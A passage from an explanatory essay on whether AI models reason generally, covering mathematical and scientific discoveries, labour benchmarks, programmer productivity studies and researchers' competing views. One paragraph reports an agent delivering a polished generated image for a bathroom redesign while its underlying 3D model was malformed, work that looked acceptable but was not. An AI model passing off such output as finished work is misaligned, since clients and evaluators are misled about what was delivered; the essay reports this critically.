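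This was a good test because the answer was known but unpublished. But the system had a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group described part of the mechanism. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had already been published and that the system had put them together. Putting published pieces together is a useful contribution to science, though a smaller one than finding missing pieces.

Credit for a later discovery is harder to divide. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are molecules, usually proteins, that speed up chemical reactions. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude had helped. But the case is weak evidence that a model can make such a discovery alone.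 How much Claude added depends on what the group already knew.

### Research on AI itself

Many experiments in AI research run entirely on computers, so an agent can carry them out without a laboratory. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference on machine learning. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it as planned.

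Sakana's system had come up with the idea, written the code, run the experiments and written the paper. People had supplied the general topic and selected the three papers to submit. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. Later that year, another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

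These papers show that agents can produce work that reviewers accept, but Yudkowsky had already argued that a paper can get good reviews without adding to knowledge. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments and may never have worked on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference, and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

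Two cases can't establish a general limit, and people who have spent months on a question may judge answers to it harshly. But the authors were also well placed to notice when working code didn't answer their question.

### Why did mathematics move first?

A reader who commented on Ngo and Yudkowsky's exchange suggested comparing scientific tasks by the quality of their feedback, and gave three examples. Predicting the shapes of proteins has good feedback, because researchers can compare a prediction with a measured shape. Writing valuable papers about new molecules is harder, even with a machine that synthesises the molecules and plenty of good feedback on the papers. The hardest is running a psychology department and improving our understanding of the mind, where feedback is so poor that many intelligent scientists fail. As feedback gets worse, a system can rely less on trial and error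 and depends more on a general ability to decide what to try and interpret the results.

By this measure, mathematics with Lean is at least as favourable as predicting protein shapes, since a proof checker needs no measurements. Suppose only one in 10,000 of a model's proposals is right. Finding a correct one would cost about $100 if each check costs one cent, but about $10 million if each check means making and testing a compound for $1,000.

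Laboratory results are also noisy. Suppose one compound in 1,000 works, and a test detects it but also passes 5% of the compounds that don't. Testing all 1,000 gives one real success and about 50 false ones. A scientist then has to decide which results to believe and which tests to repeat. Mathematicians who use Lean avoid this problem because it accepts practically no false proofs.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, give a similar explanation for the rapid progress in mathematics and coding. A language model can propose plausible molecules, but the probability it assigns to a molecule is a poor guide to whether the molecule will work. They therefore added a statistical model that learns from each experiment. For every candidate, it estimates the likely result, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A common rule for choosing what to test next is to pick the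 candidate with the highest value of

μ + kσ

where k determines how much weight to give to uncertainty. With k = 1, a molecule with an estimate of 6 and an uncertainty of 3 gets 9, while one with an estimate of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 7.5. The first is the better one to test because it might turn out to be excellent, and the result will teach the system more.

This design lets us separate some of the language model's contribution from that of the search. In antibody design, the combined system reached an average binding energy 18.2% lower (better) than the language model alone after 200 evaluations. On a task that required molecules to meet several goals at once, it scored 62.4% higher than the language model alone and 63.1% higher than a standard statistical search alone.

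The other cases mostly fit the feedback scale. Models have gone furthest in mathematics, while in biology they have depended on people to run and interpret experiments. The study by Kirgis and colleagues shows the same contrast within one project, where an agent can find out in minutes whether its code runs, but not whether the result is worth having. None of these cases comes from a field like psychology.

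Good feedback isn't enough, though. Lean can check a proof of an Erdős problem as easily as any other, yet the fixed-budget run solved only 2 of 68. Companies have also spent heavily on mathematics, so some of its lead may come from effort rather than feedback. The scale describes how much general ability a task requires, not how much a system has, so success in mathematics is compatible with either narrow or general ability.

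Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how much of the largest results came from the model itself and how much from the people and systems around it. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes gives no result for a single agent or for agents without the researchers' guidance. But OpenAI did not need 10,000 agents for most of its October results, which on average took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

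Search and verification alone can't explain the proofs either. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^100 sequences to try, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. A verifier can only reject bad steps, so the models must have been good at judging which steps were promising, at least in mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

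## Does their ability carry over to paid work?

Employers seldom have an automatic checker like Lean, so someone has to judge whether a finished report or design is good enough to use, and work that looks professional may not be. Researchers have studied evidence ranging from sample tasks to company accounts. In some studies, agents fail nearly every job, but at one company programmers doubled their output.

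### Beating a professional's version

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including law and nursing, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. The average task takes a person about seven hours.

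For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's. They were not told which was which, although a model's style sometimes identified it. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's work received that rating in about 39%, even though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's strength was the appearance of its work, such as document formatting and slide layout.

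By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Newer models have probably scored higher. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 by over 100 points on GDPval-AA, another organisation's version of the test. But those points only compare models with each other, so we can't convert them into a share of professionals matched.

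A high score also doesn't translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the average time as

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the share of attempts that are good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand took 404. With w at 39%, the total is about 360 minutes. A model 90 times as fast as a person would therefore save only 11% of the expert's time. Raising w to 74% would bring the total down to about 219 minutes, which is still more than half.

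Other experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. The formula doesn't include the cost of such a mistake if the reviewer misses it.

### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that people had already been paid to do, most of them collected from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. An agent gets the brief and the client's files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work.

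Manus, the best agent in October 2025, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

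In July 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave a score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts it at 15.8%, which is 38 projects out of 240. Part of the rise since 2025 may be due to better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. But Opus 4.8 had much the same conditions as Fable 5 and scored only 8.3%, so most of that difference probably comes from the model. (Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.)

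### Why 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other?

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index within a few months. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Freelancers had already done them for pay |
| Usual result | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
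| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the judges decide | Which version is better | Whether a client would accept the agent's version |
| Best score found | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

Models are much better with text than with images and video, so their performance depends heavily on what a project requires them to produce. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore only weak evidence of poor reasoning. An excellent lawyer would fail most of these projects too. Agents compete with a different specialist on each project, and no single freelancer could do all 240.

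The results also depend on what the judges are asked. In a comparison, an attractive layout can make up for a missing detail, and the model only has to beat one professional's attempt. But a client who ordered a 3D model can't use a picture of one, however good it looks. In one project, the agent had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic images of it. GPT-5.5's image looked good, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator and that the underlying 3D model was malformed.

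An AI judge tended to miss such problems. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center thinks the judge couldn't operate professional software well enough to find the faults, a weakness it shared with the agents that did the projects.

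Partial credit can have a similar effect on a score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models on long professional tasks with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, but its score is 77.4%, presumably because the score includes credit for partly correct work.

These tests leave out much of what employees do. GDPval tasks come with nearly all the necessary information, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if models score highly, people will delegate more tasks to them and spend more time planning and checking, rather than being replaced entirely.

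### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a research institute founded by Beth Barnes, who had commented on Ngo's 2021 document, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours, and have a model attempt each task several times. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a person needs. We can write the curve as

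probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is 8 hours and k is 1. The model has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who can't tolerate frequent failures. Both times are how long the tasks take a human, and the model itself may finish an 8-hour task in minutes.

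In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

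METR warned that month that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need both shorter and longer tasks. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, many different curves fit the results about equally well.

The tasks also come mainly from software engineering and related fields. The method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for models. Results on GDPval fit this assumption, since models did best on tasks of under two hours, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human time rose. An agent can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do two days' work in any office job.

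### Programmers with and without AI

METR has also tested whether AI helps people do their usual work. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to METR's announcement, which Willison quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

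The estimate is imprecise. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. But it also reports that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of how much AI helps them. Code that appears quickly can feel like progress even if correcting it takes longer than writing it would have.

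METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks, but it no longer trusts the data because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). If those who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate the average gain. Bowley (2026) writes in *METR's developer productivity research* that people who credited METR with finding an 18% boost had misread its results. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

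The most detailed study of a single company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

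AI may not have caused all of that. To allow for changes across the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods may understate an effect that grows with practice.

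The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in newer codebases but only 12% more in those from before 2022, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This difference may help reconcile the study with METR's trial, in which experienced developers worked on established projects, although the trial also used older models.

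The company was an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited access to AI tools and its managers encouraged people to use them. He and colleagues therefore think its gains are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

### From code to finished software

The extra code created more work for reviewers. In He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not drop suddenly, but this measure can miss faults that appear only later.

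Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or recorded changes to code, by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Yet releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the paper. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't increase.

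Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If we assume for illustration that both matter equally, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

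output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human contribution, both starting at 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays the same increases output by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would increase it by only 26%. So a huge gain in writing code is compatible with a modest gain in finished software, as long as people remain necessary for the other steps.

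A finished app is also worth little if nobody wants it. If releases rise but use doesn't, the new apps may be poor, or people may have limited time for apps. Neither would show that the models can't program.

### Revenue, adoption and profit

Companies that sell language models are earning far more than they did a year ago. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with over $20 billion in 2025. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Customers evidently think the models are worth paying for, but their spending doesn't show that the models reason, and they may also be paying for gains they only hope for.

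Use by other companies is growing more slowly. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026. Revenue can grow much faster because existing users spend more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

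McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share would not change if the firms already benefiting began to benefit much more. It also depends on managers' judgement of what caused a change in profit, and the programmers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed.

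Freelance markets show more directly whether clients replace people with AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA working paper on 49,610 Upwork freelancers, which found that demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' education, experience and ratings, and more to their hourly rate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both findings can be true, since clients may buy less of one kind of work and more of another.

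### Missing ability or slow adoption?

The effects on profit may be modest because models still lack abilities that most jobs require, or because companies haven't yet learned to use the abilities that models already have. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. He and colleagues cite research showing that computers raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work and trained people.

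Lack of ability explains agents' poor results on the Remote Labor Index better than slow adoption does, because companies don't have to reorganise before an agent can deliver a complete video or a file that opens. For programming, slow adoption probably explains more. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the estimated gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine, as we would expect if people need time to learn. But the models also improved during those months.

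The bottleneck in reviewing could support either explanation. People may have to review changes because models lack the ability to judge whether a change is safe. But if models could judge this as well as people do and companies still insisted on human review, the cause would be slow adoption or caution.

An experiment could separate the effect of a model's ability from that of learning and reorganisation by randomly giving some teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same training and the same freedom to reorganise. If the teams with the newer model finished much more useful work, the older model's ability would have been limiting the other teams. If both groups improved equally over many months, learning and reorganisation would matter more. Company records did not let He and colleagues make this comparison, because people were also using AI more as each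 new model arrived. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, a month with no new model, the effect appeared as large as those of the real releases.

New companies could provide further evidence because they have no old procedures to change. If they can use the best models however they like and still need about as many people as established firms for the same work, the models probably lack the necessary ability. If they need far fewer people, established firms have been slow to adopt what already works.

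## What do alignment researchers hold now?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that most companies get little from AI outside programming because the models lack the necessary abilities. He thinks slow adoption is an excuse, and he quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants find useful work soon after they arrive, so a machine with the same general ability should too. The comparison is slightly unfair because an employer can't hold a program responsible for its mistakes, but it makes slow adoption harder to accept as the whole explanation.

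Some researchers think something is missing, but they disagree about what. Others think more of the current training will supply whatever models still lack.

### More of the same training

On the most optimistic view, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning already produces general reasoning, and companies only have to continue. In an online debate in 2025, one proponent argued that a model trained on many varied tasks should learn a general skill of staying on course through long tasks, including ones it wasn't trained on. If so, time horizons should keep growing, and the gains in software should spread to other work. A long plateau, or years of progress in software with little elsewhere, would count against this view.

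Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland base their forecasts of AI progress partly on METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their forecasts for automated programming about a year and a half earlier. They made this change because of evidence from software, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds a more hesitant version of this view. In *My AI Opinions*, he writes that AI is in a sense already clever enough for most knowledge work, because it can answer questions in quantum physics. He thinks it falls short because it gets confused, takes little initiative, misjudges its situation and makes things up, and he believes all of this is improving. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.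 He takes seriously the possibility of a missing ingredient, since one of his reasons for a later date is that AI might need to keep learning "in a way that hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

### Learning after training

A model's weights normally stop changing when its developer releases it. The model can still use the information in its context, such as a user's instructions or its own notes, but it normally lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to go on learning as a person does for years after starting a new job.

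Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies the algorithms of the brain, argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people. A model might train on complete records of people learning chess, from their first game to mastery, and then be given a game that nobody has ever played. A human beginner would change with practice, and after some years might have ideas about the game that nobody had at the start. To imitate this person, the model would have to predict the result of years of changes in a brain while its own weights stayed the same. Byrnes thinks the right answer is far outside what such a model can represent, "regardless of context size". Engineers could add a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, but then the learning would come from that program and not from imitation.

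This is a good argument about imitation, but current models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. In a passage that readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed, Byrnes said he was not commenting on whether developers could turn this later training into real continual learning, though he believed they couldn't. One reader replied that a model does learn continually during reinforcement learning, until its developer stops the process before release. Another thought companies had little reason to let a released model keep learning when they would replace it within months.

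Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a matter of managing what is in a model's context. People in the industry disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and that Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said it might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

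A missing ingredient might not take long to develop, either. One alignment researcher compared a language model to a genius who cannot form new memories and has trouble staying on task. Such a person would be almost useless at work, but would not need to be any cleverer to become useful. On this view, engineers could leave the language model as it is and build the missing parts around it.

The best evidence against Byrnes would be a model with fixed weights that became an expert at something unfamiliar through practice alone. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports some relevant results from video games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and in June Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. But the internet is full of guides to these games. *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, is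 a better test because there is less for a model to remember about it. Agents with software built specially for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. That is well short of a top player with 50 hours of practice, though the agents had probably practised for less time.

The mathematical results are some evidence against Byrnes's wider pessimism, though they came after his post. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by building on one another's results, so notes can evidently support a long inquiry. Notes may work less well in fields without a proof checker, where an early mistake can stay in them and mislead everyone who reads them.

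### The bear case

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) gives a pessimistic forecast of how far language models can go. Ruthenis thinks that a model can solve only isolated problems whose solutions are in its training data, and others very close to them. More training adds to the problems it can solve in this way. He argues that people overestimate how well models generalise because they have little idea what the training data contains. As evidence, he gives pairs of very similar tasks where a model can do one but not the other, although any person who could do the first could do the second.

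He also argues that fluent models seem cleverer than they are because users interpret vague output generously and choose which suggestions to follow up, so they do some of the thinking without noticing. Suppose someone brainstorms with a model for 20 rounds and picks the best of eight ideas each time. Each choice supplies only three bits of information, or 60 bits in all, but a model that chose at random would find the same path about once in 10^18 attempts. The model writes nearly all the text, so the user may feel that it did nearly all the work.

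Taylor Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, suggests a cause for the isolated points. He argues that a very large network has so much room that it need not reduce its knowledge to general principles. It might learn separately in psychology and in software testing that correlation is not causation, and never connect the two. He also claims that a model loses all its intermediate thinking after each token. This is overstated, because a transformer can use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens. Finding one shared representation that a model uses in many fields would count against his first argument.

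In March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable tools for particular tasks but would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. He doubted that models would solve mathematics, and said that his other predictions might be invalid if they did. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a follow-up from autumn 2025, compares current models to sleepwalkers because they seem to respond to problems they remember rather than to the one in front of them.

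| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Models are generally intelligent now and keep improving | 5% |
| Impending awakening | At some point they suddenly become generally intelligent | 10% |
| Sleepwalking Singularity | They never do, but they automate the research that improves them, with dramatic results | 5% |
| Dead to the world | They never do, and automated research fails or leads to little | 80% |

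The follow-up also interprets success in mathematics differently. A person who spends ten years on a proof usually has to invent new concepts, partly because human memory is limited. A model can keep far more in its context and recall an obscure theorem that fits, so it might prove the same result without a new idea. Models could therefore automate formal proof in all four scenarios, but in the pessimistic ones they could not invent something like information theory or category theory.

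This revision came before the results of 2026, so it was not an excuse for them. But it means that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't refute the pessimistic scenarios, and the 80% has yet to face a test of that kind. Other parts of *A Bear Case* have fared worse. Ruthenis wrote that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough, which is hard to reconcile with the enormous Lean proof that Claude helped to write. His point about choosing between ideas has held up better, since Alpöge picked the approach and a few such choices may have mattered enormously.

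### Has a language model had a new idea?

Cole Wyeth made the sceptics' boldest claim, writing that language models had "never done anything important" and had made "precisely zero" new connections or insights in any area of science, although they had memorised more than any person could. In early 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample.

Demski heard of a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model gave a plausible explanation and suggested a change to the setup that solved the problem. The chemist assumed that the idea was somewhere on the internet, but couldn't find it even when he knew what to look for. The story is a rumour, and a failed search is weak evidence that nobody had written the idea down.

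Demski also proposed a mechanism. To predict text well, a model may combine scattered facts into a picture of the world that can include things nobody stated. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Demski acknowledged that people already knew where Paris was, so it remained open whether models would also work out things nobody knew.

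People replied with candidates, such as DeepMind's FunSearch, which had used a language model to write millions of programs. A few of these programs solved part of the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a set of 512. One person objected that the model was only a component in a search that DeepMind's engineers had designed.

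A mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez was a harder case. Language models had suggested an interesting conjecture and found a clearer proof than the human one, but they had also written many wrong proofs, which the mathematicians threw out. A commenter pointed out that mathematicians working alone also think of several half-formed ideas and reject most of them. If we credit the whole insight to the person until the machine can do everything, the machine will seem to become independent suddenly, even if its share of the work has grown for years. Wyeth said the example changed his mind slightly, and that he would be convinced if mathematicians who worked with language models began to outdo those who worked alone.

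He also said that proving any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had invented the conjecture for that purpose. Models clearly met this standard in 2026. His more general standard was producing conceptual knowledge, and whether the Riemann proof meets it will remain unclear until someone can explain what the proof contains.

Wyeth had changed his position before those proofs appeared. Late in 2025, he wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, though he still hadn't seen one produce a very convincing original insight. After Claude Opus 4.6's result on METR's tasks in early 2026, he conceded a bet with Kokotajlo and said that AGI would more likely than not arrive very soon. Of the sceptics discussed here, he made the claim that was easiest to refute and has changed his mind the most.

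It now makes more sense to ask how many discoveries models contribute to than whether they contribute to any. METR's short analysis *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that people were finding software security flaws much faster than before, and new mathematical results somewhat faster. The discovery of better algorithms and other optimisations had not sped up dramatically. METR could count only public discoveries, and warned that progress in mathematics is hard to measure objectively.

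### Where answers are easy to check

A third group of researchers accepts that the models' ability is real but thinks it depends on verifiers, which supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Large gains in work that is hard to check would count against this view.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) gives an extreme forecast of this kind. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the limit would be more like hours or days. The same model could therefore complete a ten-year project but still fail one time in ten at a task that takes a person a day.

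In early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) described the hope that reasoning learned on checkable problems would spread to everything else. The new models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this made him expect AGI later. About six months later, 80,000 Hours reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the mood had reversed. But much of the new evidence, such as longer software tasks and mathematical breakthroughs, came from the same checkable fields.

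Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a better comparison, because she made them in January for several kinds of task. By August, progress in mathematics was clearly ahead of her expectations. Several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She had given only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal, and she thought models had met the spirit of that forecast. Some people disagreed because the models might not explain their proofs well enough. Progress in planning was roughly what she had expected. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 was still far off.

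The verifier view predicts this difference. A caterer may discover a mistake only on the day of the wedding, and nobody can repeat the same wedding 10,000 times to compare plans. But heavier investment in mathematics could also explain part of the difference. Some companies expect progress in mathematics to help with everything else. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that people in industry see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

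### How long would a gap last?

Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) discusses the idea that AGI needs a new approach. According to readers who discussed it on Astral Codex Ten, one of its main arguments is that AI companies are content to make present models larger because this still works. If it stopped working, the argument goes, they could all turn their researchers to finding a new approach at once, and would probably find one if it exists.

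*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* treats the wait for a theoretical breakthrough as memoryless, meaning that the years already spent waiting don't tell us whether it is close. If the average wait is m years, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If the average wait is ten years, the chance that it ends within five is 39%. If a sudden research effort halved the average, that chance would rise to 63%. Alexander's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a shorter wait, but it doesn't rule out a long one. It is also possible that more researchers would mostly repeat one another's failures.

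Some of the readers thought the gap lay in what they called hyperpolation, which means estimating in a direction where there is no data. Someone who has measured the height of the ground along a road can estimate it between two measurements or a little past the last one. To estimate the height of a hill beside the road, they would have to go in a direction they never measured. These readers believed that new theories, good jokes and worthwhile stories require hyperpolation, and that models are consistently bad at it. Another reader replied that people also find it harder than ordinary generalisation, so the difficulty alone doesn't show that a new approach is necessary.

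One reader also offered a small counterexample. After he described an invented society at length, including its theory of souls, Microsoft's Copilot replied that, on this theory, the heroine was not literally her parents' child, which could cause a conflict between them. He had already seen this implication but hadn't mentioned it. He had found every other model he tried useless.

### Doubt about language models, and about safety

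Critics outside alignment research often give different reasons. LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). Marcus disputed that month that GPT-6 Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*). *2025 in AI predictions* also records his forecast that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product".

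Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the essay in The Yale Review, thinks that people learn differently from language models because they have bodies and motives and actively look for information. Her evidence is the models' strange mistakes. In one test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Her case would be weaker if newer models reliably ignored such details in many kinds of problems. She also quotes Sutskever, who once argued that predicting text well requires understanding it. By autumn 2025 he thought that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people".

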